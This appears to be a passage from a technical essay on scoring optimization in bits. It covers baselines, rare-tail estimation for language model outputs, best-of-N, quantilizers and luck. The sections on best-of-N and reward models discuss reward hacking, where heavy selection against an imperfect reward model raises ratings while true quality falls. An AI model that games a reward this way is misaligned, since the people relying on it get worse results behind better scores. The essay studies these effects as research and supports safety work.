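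With natural selection the gap can be larger still. Suppose ten mutations arise in a population and selection keeps the best possible combination of them. There are 1,024 combinations, so if no other does as well, selection scores 10 bits. If we instead compare a gene of 1,000 bases with random sequences of that length, the score could be as high as 2,000 bits. The first score measures what selection did with a recent batch of mutations, while the second gives selection credit for the whole gene.

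Yudkowsky suggests another baseline, the basic level of intelligence that people tend to take for granted when they judge a solution. They give little credit for an "obvious" solution, even if it would be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. Suppose a puzzle has 1,024 possible answers and one is correct. A machine that finds it scores 10 bits against random guessing, but only 1 bit against adults if half of them can solve the puzzle. Yudkowsky thinks people in 2008 said AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing it with ordinary human ability, and it fell short of even the obvious solutions. For a job applicant, a baseline of typical applicants is more informative than one of random muscle movements. But the score then depends on which people we choose, and it will fall if they improve.

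### Matching worlds with and without the optimizer

Suppose that an optimizer S always brings about X6, and that all eight outcomes would be equally likely if S didn't exist. We would normally say that S scores 2 bits. But a complete description of the final state of the world includes whether S existed. S brought about "X6 with S", which is impossible in a world without S. "X0 with S" is also impossible, since S would have prevented it. To give S a score of 2 bits, we therefore need a reason to count X0 with S and X0 without S as the same outcome.

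We need a rule for matching the worlds. The usual one is coarse-graining, which means treating states as a single outcome if they are alike in the respects we have chosen. In the robot example, we can describe the room by where the toys are and ignore the robot in the corner, the electricity it used and the marks it left on the carpet, as long as we are indifferent to them.

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the optimizer is harder when the optimizer has large effects. Suppose we want to score a city's railway planners on how well the trains connect the suburbs. Without the planners, those suburbs might not exist. We would then have to compare the actual city with the city without planners on something broader, such as how quickly people can get to work.

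We could try to avoid matching by putting all worlds, with and without S, into one ordering. The formula allows this because it uses only the default weight of the worlds that rank at least as high as the actual one. But if S values its own existence above everything else, only worlds with S rank that high. Those worlds have no default weight, so S scores infinitely many bits just for existing. We would still need to decide whether S's existence should affect the ranking.

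### Forgetting the agent and nothing else

The friend driving to the airport raises a further problem, because our beliefs about the outcome already take the friend's abilities and goal into account. We don't know the city, so we can't predict any of the turns, but we are quite sure that we will arrive. If we put that chance at 95% and use our actual beliefs as the default distribution, the friend scores 0.07 bits for getting us there. To get 15.8 bits, we had to imagine a driver who turned at random. We set aside our knowledge that the friend knows the way and wants to reach the airport, but kept our knowledge of the roads, the working car and the airport's location.

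People can often do this easily, but a general procedure is much harder to write down, because it would have to work out which part of our knowledge concerns the agent. That seems to require a way to detect agents. If we already know where the agent is, we can use the score to check how much difference it makes. But if we hoped to find agents by looking for high scores, we would need to find them first to calculate the scores.

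One way around this is to delete nothing and compare the system's actual history with all the histories it could have had. The actual history stands out if most of the others end less well. This method requires a measure over histories, and it gives no credit to some reliable systems. A ball released anywhere in a crater ends up at the bottom. Since every history ends equally well, the ball scores zero, even though Altair wants rolling into a basin to count as optimization.

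Another way is to keep our actual beliefs and ask whether we would copy the agent's choice if we knew it. If we wanted to get to the airport and saw our friend turn left, we would turn left too. This lets us treat the friend as an agent without imagining a random driver, but it gives a yes or no answer rather than a number of bits.

### Does full knowledge make the score disappear?

Garrett Baker, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to using probabilities at all. He argued that if the score measures surprise, then learning more about how an agent works should make its results count as less optimized. Someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows what result it will reach would have to say that it isn't optimizing.

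Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, whatever we actually believe. Someone who knows the algorithm perfectly will find the result less surprising, but they can still estimate how surprising it would be without the optimizer, and their knowledge doesn't change the score.

Baker objected that nothing would ever be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared the proposal to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that Yudkowsky's formula is meant to measure optimization, not define it, just as we can measure an object's length without defining an object as something that has a length. Altair defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering.

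This answers the objection about definitions, but another commenter argued that the measure still depends on finding the right default distribution, which they called "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a good default distribution should reflect that. But to know that tacos are less likely to turn up in the desert, we have to work out what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what we were trying to measure.

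The robot example was a reply to Baker. Its 11 bits come from the owner's beliefs about the room without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot itself. The more certain the owner is that the room would have been untidy, the higher the robot scores. When the other commenter insisted that someone with complete information would have no alternatives to compare, the defender of the robot offered to drop the talk of imagined worlds. We can set up the messy room, run the robot and record the result, then set up the room the same way and record what happens without the robot.

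I think the defender is right that the score doesn't shrink to zero as we learn more, but complete knowledge causes a different failure.

If we knew what would have happened in the room without the robot, our default distribution would put all its weight on that outcome. The robot would then score zero bits if the room would have been tidy anyway, and infinitely many if not. To get a figure like 11 bits, we need to average over something, such as the outcomes that are possible given what we know about this room, or a large collection of similar rooms. One trial with the robot and one without isn't enough. If we left 2,048 similar rooms without a robot and found one tidy, we could report 11 bits without referring to anyone's beliefs, but we would have to say which rooms we counted as similar.

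Altair hopes to eventually avoid depending on an observer. He suggests that a system is being objectively optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling, as when water freezes into an ice cube, though he was still working out the mathematics. As it stands, the suggestion involves no preference ordering, so it can't replace the ordinal score for judging whether things got better.

### Reporting the score

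There is no single correct reference measure, so a score should always come with a description of the one used. For example, "the robot scored 11 bits" is incomplete until we add "compared with the same room on days when it was away", which lets another person check or dispute the score. The description should cover which outcomes we included, how we weighted them and, if we imagined removing the optimizer, what we put in its place. The weights might come from equal counting, experiments, or samples of a language model's output. If we weight plans instead of outcomes, we should say so, because that gives a different measure.

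We should also calculate the score under two or three plausible measures. If the robot scores 11 bits against an empty room and 12 against an idle robot, the choice between them hardly matters. If it scores 2 bits against a world where the owner might have hired a cleaner, readers should see that figure too. As with orderings, we should choose the measures before looking at the results.

Comparisons between optimizers are usually safer than single scores, provided that we use the same outcomes, ordering and measure for both. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* recommended a common space of outcomes for this reason. The total weight cancels when we subtract one score from another:

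OP(x) − OP(y) = log₂ ( μ{z : z ≽ y} / μ{z : z ≽ x} )

Suppose one agent prints 0 and another prints 999, and smaller is better. With a ten-digit printer, they score 33.2 and 23.3 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, they score 66.4 and 56.5. The difference is 9.97 bits in both cases, so adding worse outcomes to the set doesn't change it.

Other changes to the measure do affect the gap between two agents' scores. If we give each number n the weight 1/((n+1)(n+2)), the agent that prints 0 is ahead by only about 1 bit. If we add eight impossible outcomes above X7, the gap between X7 and X6 shrinks from 1 bit to 0.15. But under any single measure, the agent with the better outcome never scores lower, because its tail lies entirely inside the other agent's tail.

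## Calculating and estimating the number

Outside small formal problems, we usually have to estimate the tail probability, and the method we use limits how many bits we can claim.

### An exact case

We can calculate the tail probability for a Rubik's cube by counting positions. The cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 of them, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and we treat them as equally likely, as for any thoroughly scrambled puzzle. Suppose we rank positions by the fewest moves needed to solve them, counting any twist of one face as one move. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) list how many positions require each number of moves. They proved that no position needs more than 20.

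| Moves from solved | Positions at least as good | Ordinal score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.2 |
| 1 | 19 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 262 | 57.2 |
| 3 | 3,502 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 27.4 |
| 15 | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 8.8 |
| 16 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 |
| 17 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 |
| 18 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05 |
| 20 | all | 0 |

For the cube three moves away, we add up the positions at distances 0 to 3, which gives 1 + 18 + 243 + 3,240 = 3,502. Dividing the total number of positions by 3,502 and taking the base-two logarithm gives 53.5 bits. Near the solved state, each extra move away lowers the score by a little under 4 bits, because each distance has about 13 times as many positions as the one before. About 97% of all positions are at least 17 moves away, so nearly every random scramble scores under 2 bits.

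The counts are exact up to distance 15 and estimated after that, but the estimates hardly affect the scores. If an estimated tail is 10% too large, the score is 0.14 bits too low. To score the three-move cube, we needed only the total and the few thousand positions at the top of the table.

Finding where a given cube belongs in the table can be harder. On a good desktop computer, Rokicki and colleagues could find the shortest solution for about one random position every three seconds, but some solution of 20 moves or fewer for 3,900 positions a second. Any solution, even if it isn't the shortest, gives a minimum score. If a program solves a cube in 14 moves, the cube is at most 14 moves from solved and scores at least 12.5 bits.

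Under a pass-or-fail ordering, in which the solved cube passes and all other positions tie, the solved cube still scores 65.2 bits, but the three-move cube scores zero, the same as a random scramble.

A smaller change to the ordering can also affect the score. Some cube enthusiasts count a half twist as two moves. By that count, a cube one half twist from solved is two moves away and 127 positions are at least as good, so its score falls from 61.0 to 58.2 bits.

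### Estimating by sampling

Most systems don't come with a table like this, but if we can draw outcomes at random from the default distribution, we can count how many are at least as good as the one we are scoring. If 10 out of 10,000 draws are at least as good, we estimate the tail probability at 1/1,000 and the score at about 10 bits.

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of hits, meaning draws at least as good as the outcome being measured. With k hits, the standard error is roughly 1.44/√k bits, which is 0.46 bits for 10 hits and 0.14 bits for 100, whether they took a thousand draws or a billion.

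If there are no hits, we can only give a minimum score. If the tail probability is p, the chance that n independent draws all miss the tail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the tail were any larger, we would have had at least a 95% chance of a hit. So a million draws without a hit support the claim that the tail probability is below 3 in a million, and that the score is at least 18.3 bits.

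The samples don't support an exact score, which could be 19 bits or 1,000. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the sample average is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ (33 bits) from 10⁻²⁰ (66 bits).

Each extra bit doubles the number of draws we need. To confirm the three-move cube's 53.5 bits by scrambling cubes at random, we would need about 12 quadrillion scrambles on average to get a single hit.

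### Reaching rarer tails

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by making rare outcomes common and then correcting for the change. Suppose the tail probability is one in a million. We draw from a modified distribution in which every outcome in the tail is 100,000 times as likely, so about one draw in ten is a hit. In 1,000 draws we get about 100 hits, and we count each one as 1/100,000 of a hit. That makes 0.001 hits in 1,000 draws, or one in a million, which gives a score of 19.9 bits.

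We need to know how much more likely we made each outcome, and the modified distribution has to cover the whole tail. If it leaves out some good outcomes that the default distribution could produce, our estimate of the tail's probability is too low and the score is too high.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to find how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives such answers more often, then reweight the results. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. With 500 ordinary samples and no harmful answers, we could only claim 7.4 bits.

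Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on rarer events, using small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model given random input would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, or 16.6 to 29.9 bits. They allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity or outputs and extrapolated into the tail were less accurate, but still beat ordinary sampling.

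Importance sampling only works if we can find some hits. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can, in practice, find an input that produces a chosen code. But if we assume that the codes are effectively random, we can calculate without sampling that the probability of a chosen code is 2⁻²⁵⁶, which gives a score of 256 bits.

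Parulekar and Liu (2026) found the same weakness when they retested Wu and Hilton's methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often produced no hits and so estimated their probability as zero, which would make the ordinal score infinite. The best extrapolation method instead tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially the smallest ones, which would make the scores too low.

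Parulekar and Liu proposed using multilevel splitting, which approaches the tail in stages. We draw a batch of outcomes, keep the best quarter, replace the rest with variations on those we kept, and repeat. Each round adds 2 bits, so ten rounds reach a tail of one in 4¹⁰, or 20 bits. Their version was less biased than the extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Splitting usually did better when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, and extrapolation did better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger. Someone claiming a minimum number of bits should also prefer to overestimate the tail probability, because the claimed minimum will then be too low rather than too high.

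Splitting requires an ordering that distinguishes near misses from complete failures. A pass-or-fail ordering ranks all failures equally, so there is no best quarter to keep and we need a substitute score. Parulekar and Liu used how far the target token fell short of the model's top choice. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to text as the model writes it. They sample only from the original model and concentrate on unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

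### Extrapolating from ordinary outcomes

If we can't get any hits, we can fit a curve to the outcomes we do have and extend it. This takes little computation, but the answer may depend mostly on which curve we choose. Suppose the best 1% of outcomes have a quality above 2.33 and the best 0.1% have a quality above 3.09, and we want to score an outcome with a quality of 6. Both figures fit a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the outcome 29.9 bits. They also fit a curve whose tail shrinks by the same factor with each additional point of quality, which gives 22.6 bits. We couldn't tell which score was right from these two figures alone.

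In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to make a language model reveal dangerous information. They tested how well a small set of prompts could predict a tail probability, the share of a much larger set that would exceed a given risk. Their method uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. They transformed the risks so that the logarithm of the tail probability should fall in a straight line, then fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts.

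They tested cases in which the true share was so small that the initial set would contain fewer than one such prompt on average. With initial sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of six or seven, which is 2.5 to 2.8 bits. When they instead fitted a log-normal distribution to the whole initial set, the average error was 11 to 13 bits, so the shape of the bulk of the distribution predicted its tail poorly.

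They checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the initial set, so their results support extending the curve by about 10 bits. Testing a longer extension would have required far more prompts. An extrapolated score should therefore be reported with the curve used to calculate it and the number of bits at which the data end.

### Best-of-N

We don't have to estimate the tail when we know the optimizer drew N outcomes from the default distribution and kept the best. This procedure, called best-of-N, is a common way to improve the output of language models. The model writes N responses to the same prompt, a reward model (a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer) rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one.

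If there are no ties, the tail probability u of a random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, since 10% of draws are in the top 10%, 1% in the top 1%, and so on. Its ordinal score in natural logarithms, −ln u, therefore exceeds any value s ≥ 0 with probability e⁻ˢ. A light bulb's lifetime in hours has the same distribution if the bulb lasts an hour on average and its chance of failing in the next moment doesn't depend on its age.

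The winner's score is then like the lifetime of the last of N bulbs to fail. While all N are lit, we wait 1/N hours on average for the first failure. With N − 1 left, the next takes another 1/(N − 1) hours, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full hour more. The total is H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

expected ordinal score of the winner = H_N / ln 2

We can use the same bulbs to find the KL divergence of the winners from the default distribution. An outcome with tail probability u is N(1 − u)ᴺ⁻¹ times as common among winners as among ordinary draws, because any of the N draws could be the winner and the other N − 1 all have to be worse. The divergence is the winners' average of the logarithm of this ratio, which is ln N plus N − 1 times their average of ln(1 − u). For a random draw, −ln(1 − u) is also distributed like a bulb's lifetime. The winner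 has the smallest u, so this time it corresponds to the first bulb to fail, with an average of 1/N. The result is

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, the units we get from natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits.

| N | Expected ordinal score (bits) | log₂ N | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 14.4 |

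The middle figure, log₂ N, is the number of bits needed to identify which of the N draws won. It is also the KL divergence we would get by restricting the default distribution to its best 1/N. But best-of-N sometimes selects an outcome outside that fraction. With 16 draws, there is a 36% chance that none of them is in the best sixteenth, so the winners overlap more with ordinary outcomes and the divergence is only 2.6 bits, rather than 4.

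The expected score is higher than log₂ N because it averages over individual winners, and a few of them are much further into the tail than 1/N. Even a single draw, with no selection, scores 1.4 bits on average. As N grows, the expected score approaches 0.83 bits above log₂ N, and the divergence approaches 1.44 bits below it. Someone who says that best-of-1,000 applies "10 bits of optimization" could reasonably mean any of the three, so they should say which.

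### When the formulas overstate the bits

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula for D, which researchers have often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for N = 1,000.

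The expected ordinal score has the same problem. For N = 1,000, H_N / ln 2 gives 10.8 bits, but the better output has a tail probability of 1/2, so it scores 1 bit however many draws it took. Our derivation assumed that each draw had a different rank, but here nearly every draw repeated one of the same two outputs.

The formula for D is nearly exact when we are unlikely to draw the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ nats. If δ is one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats for N = 16, but the bound rises to about 2 nats for N = 1,000. Long responses usually have tiny individual probabilities, so the formula suits them much better than one-word answers.

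Tied ratings cause the same problem even when every response is different. If the rating is only pass or fail, and half of all responses pass, best-of-N cannot achieve more than 1 bit by either measure.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner beats a fresh draw from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Going from N = 16 to N = 1,000 raises this limit only from 94% to 99.9%, but it more than doubles the expected score in bits. Whether the extra bits are worth having depends on how much better the top responses are.

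### Spending bits on an imperfect reward

These scores all use the same preference ordering that was used to select the outcome. A reward model only approximates what people want, so the response it rates highest out of 1,000 can score much lower under people's own preferences.

Suppose the reward model's rating is the true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The best-rated of 1,000 responses will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in its rating. Half of that advantage in rating points comes from the noise, so the response is 2.3 standard deviations above average in true quality. It therefore scores 10.7 bits by rating but only 6.5 bits by true quality.

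With noise like this, further selection still helps, but less than the ratings suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that further selection can also do harm. Paying people to judge enough responses would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, selected responses using the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

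As N increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

According to the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If it peaked at 2 nats, or about 19 draws, it would return to its starting value at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws. The selected responses would then be no better, on average, than the first one drawn, despite more than 400 times as much sampling as at the peak.

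Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because strong selection finds responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

Gao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to get higher ratings. It took much more KL divergence to produce the same improvement and the same decline. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes still add to the divergence. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different methods have applied.

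The decline can begin early if the training data is noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were noise. Performance got worse once N exceeded 16. At N = 16, the expected score under the reward model's ordering is less than 5 bits.

Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline at first and improve later, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). For problems with a checkable answer, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when each happens. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-rated correct response beats the highest-rated incorrect one. With a few draws, this depends mostly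 on which group has the higher average rating, and with many draws, on which has more extreme ratings.

So if correct responses have higher ratings on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. For normally distributed ratings, the best incorrect response catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

where μ is the average rating, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct responses have an average rating one point higher and a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect responses have a standard deviation of 1.4, N* is about 23. If it is 1.3, N* is about 259. Such a small difference in spread would be easy to miss, so it's safer to check accuracy at several values of N than to rely on this formula alone.

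Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each. Correct responses had higher average ratings, but the ratings of incorrect ones often varied more. The researchers then tried a rule that estimates N* from the ratings alone and stops sampling there. With the reward model that most often produced declines in accuracy, the rule achieved higher accuracy with fewer samples on the problems where more sampling did harm. Where accuracy rose steadily, stopping early didn't improve it.

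The amount of preference data also limits how many bits are worth spending. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the logarithm is 6.4 nats, or 9.2 bits. Each doubling of the data adds about one useful bit.

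This limit applies to the best possible method, so a particular reward model may become misleading much sooner. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, Aouad and colleagues found that a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

Other researchers have tried to make the reward itself more reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The paper also suggests why one method of penalizing large departures from the original model did little better than ordinary best-of-N: the divergence of best-of-N from that model grows only with the logarithm of N, so it stays fairly close unless N is enormous.

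### Quantilizers

If too many bits are dangerous, we can set a limit in advance. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed doing this with a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions that we trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. An ordinary maximizer always takes the top-ranked action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version that also handles ties at the cutoff, by including tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities until the total probability is exactly q.

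A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q = 1/1,024, the limit is a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, and the KL divergence can't exceed 10 bits either. The ordinal score of a single action has no such limit, because the quantilizer may pick the best one. Without ties, the quantilizer's average score is 11.4 bits.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. If we choose at random from a large enough heap, we will almost certainly get a good one. Suppose there are a million apples and the rotten one looks the best. A maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 picks it only about 0.1% of the time, even if we don't know which apple is rotten. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause an average harm of c, the quantilizer's average harm is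 at most c/q, however badly its utility function ranks the actions.

Best-of-N gives a similar guarantee, since no outcome can become more than N times as likely as in the default distribution. Best-of-1,024 would also pick the rotten apple about 0.1% of the time. Unlike a quantilizer, which treats the whole top fraction alike, best-of-N favours the highest-ranked outcomes within the tail, where an imperfect reward is often least reliable.

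The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If one apple in a hundred is rotten, and the rotten ones look best, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 will always pick a rotten apple. The limit applies to each choice separately. Over ten independent choices at 10 bits each, a particular sequence of actions could become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so a disaster that takes several steps could still become much more probable.

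Limiting the bits also means giving up good actions along with bad ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers methods of this kind and expects them to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of a system's planning and not just the harmful part. The loss depends on the task. If one plan in five is good enough, a quantilizer needs little more than 2 bits to succeed reliably. If only one in a billion works, it needs about 30 bits, and an action with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution could then become almost certain.

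## Scoring uncertain and repeated results

Yudkowsky's formula scores one outcome that has already happened, so a lucky outcome gets the full score. Suppose ten million people each pick a lottery ticket at random, one ticket wins, and the losing tickets all tie. The winner did nothing that the losers didn't do, but the winner's tail probability is one in ten million, which gives a score of 23.3 bits. Choosing the best of 60,000 random samples scores 16.7 bits on average.

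### Averaging out luck

The usual repair is to average the score over everything the optimizer might have produced. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the score of an action a in this way:

average score of a = Σ Pₐ(x) OP(x)

Here Pₐ(x) is the probability that the action leads to outcome x, and OP(x) is the ordinal score of x, which we still calculate from the default distribution. Picking a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of scoring 23.3 bits and otherwise scores zero, so it averages about 0.000002 bits.

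A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed the same average after thinking about a robot that solves puzzles. Suppose the puzzle has our eight equally likely states, and the robot always leaves it in X6 or X7, but we don't know how often it reaches each. Three runs end in X6, X6 and X7, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits, for a mean of 2.33 bits. The robot's true average may be higher. If it reaches X7 80% of the time, it averages 2.8 bits, but in about 10% of three-run sets it would still reach X7 at most once.

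We can run the robot again, but many optimizers act only once. The commenter imagines having exerted a trillion bits of optimization on the universe over a lifetime, when the average over many reruns of the same life would be only a million. Nobody can rerun a life, so the average has to come from a model, and it depends on what the model allows to vary. For example, the lottery winner's average score falls almost to zero if each rerun has a fresh draw, but stays at 23.3 bits if the draw and the choice of ticket are fixed.

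We could instead score the worst result over a set of starting states. Suppose one robot reaches X5 from all eight starting states, while another reaches X7 from seven of them but gets stuck in X1 from the eighth.

| | Average score (bits) | Worst score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always reaches X5 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Reaches X7, but sometimes gets stuck in X1 | 2.65 | 0.19 |

The worst score suits a buyer who needs a machine that never fails badly. It also handles the lottery, because a ticket loses in some possible draws and so has a worst score of zero. But a single hopeless starting state gives every optimizer a score near zero. Even an excellent doctor's worst result over all possible patients is a death, so we would have to choose the set of patients carefully.

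### A blind draw doesn't score zero

A blind draw from the eight outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, or 1.44 if outcomes vary continuously. The average is above zero because no outcome has a negative score to offset the lucky draws.

A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tail probability is a p-value for the hypothesis that no optimizer is present, where "extreme" means high in the preference ordering. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, call the negative logarithm of a p-value an S-value. When the hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the S-value averages 1 nat, or 1.44 bits, which they describe as "noise".

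Ties and small sets of outcomes lower this figure. For m equally likely outcomes without ties, a blind draw averages

log₂ m − log₂(m!) / m

which is 0.5 bits for two outcomes, 1.09 for eight and 1.38 for 64. Under a pass-or-fail ordering in which one outcome in a thousand passes, it is only 0.01 bits. Anyone who wants to subtract the score of a blind draw should therefore calculate it for the ordering they are using.

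The statistician I. J. Good made this kind of subtraction in the 1950s. Greenland and Rafi decided against it because it makes some S-values negative, which is awkward for a measure of information against a hypothesis. A negative score could be useful for optimization because it shows that a process does worse than chance. For example, a process that always produces X0 scores −1.09 bits after the subtraction.

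The subtraction doesn't correct for luck, since the lottery winner still scores 23.3 bits. It also doesn't affect comparisons between optimizers, because they all lose the same amount. And it puts zero in an odd place, because the score of a process that always produces X4 falls from 1 bit to −0.09. A blind draw would be worse than X4 half the time and better only three times in eight, so that process should not score below zero.

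In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader suggests instead subtracting the average score that the achieved distribution gets when it is used as its own default. For an even chance of X6 or X7, the average score under the original default is 2.5 bits. If we treat that even chance as the default, X7 has a tail probability of 1/2 and X6 has a tail probability of 1, so they score 1 bit and 0 bits, for an average of 0.5. The difference is 2 bits, which is also the KL divergence.

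| What the process produces | Average score | Minus a blind draw's average | Minus its own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw from all eight | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Always X0 | 0 | −1.09 | 0 |
| Even chance of X0 or X1 | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Always X4 | 1 | −0.09 | 1 |
| Always X6 | 2 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Even chance of X4 or X7 | 2 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Even chance of X6 or X7 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 2 |

The last column gives zero to a blind draw and leaves the scores of guaranteed outcomes unchanged, but it can misrank options at the bottom of the ordering. An even chance of X0 or X1 scores 0.40 bits less than a guaranteed X0, even though it is never worse and is better half the time.

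Another way to get a sensible zero is to ask what size of best-of-N would have produced results like these. If K results have tail probabilities u₁ to u_K, and outcomes vary continuously, the value of N that makes the results most likely is

N = K / Σ −ln(1 − uᵢ)

For blind draws this comes out near 1, or about zero bits. It also penalizes failures much more than the average score does. Suppose nine results are exactly at the edge of the best 1% and the tenth is at the edge of the worst 1%. The average score is 6.0 bits, but the best fit is N = 2.1, or 1.1 bits. The fitted N is small because best-of-100 would almost never produce anything as bad as the tenth result. If a process works well but occasionally breaks down, no value of N describes it properly, and it would be better to report the breakdowns separately.

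### Gambles

The average score can also misrank gambles. An even chance of X4 (1 bit) or X7 (3 bits) averages 2 bits, the same as a certain X6, but which option is better depends on the utilities of the three outcomes.

| Utilities | Even chance of X4 or X7 | Certain X6 |
|---|---|---|
| X0 to X7 are worth 0 to 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | about five trillion | 6 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion and X6 is worth one less | about five trillion | almost ten trillion |

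The outcomes have the same order in every row, so their ordinal scores are the same too. The gamble averages 2 bits in each row, even though it is slightly worse than X6 in the first, enormously better in the second and enormously worse in the third.

This example comes from Stuart Armstrong. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommends his discussion of the subject. Armstrong began with Yudkowsky's comparison between the score and entropy. To find the entropy of a system that could be in either of two states, we average the entropies of the states and add the uncertainty about which one it is in. The same rule would give the gamble an average of 2 bits plus 1 bit of uncertainty, or 3 bits. But getting X7 for certain also scores 3 bits, and a gamble with an even chance of something worse can't be as good. So uncertainty can't add to the score the way it adds to entropy, and the table shows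 that averaging alone doesn't work either.

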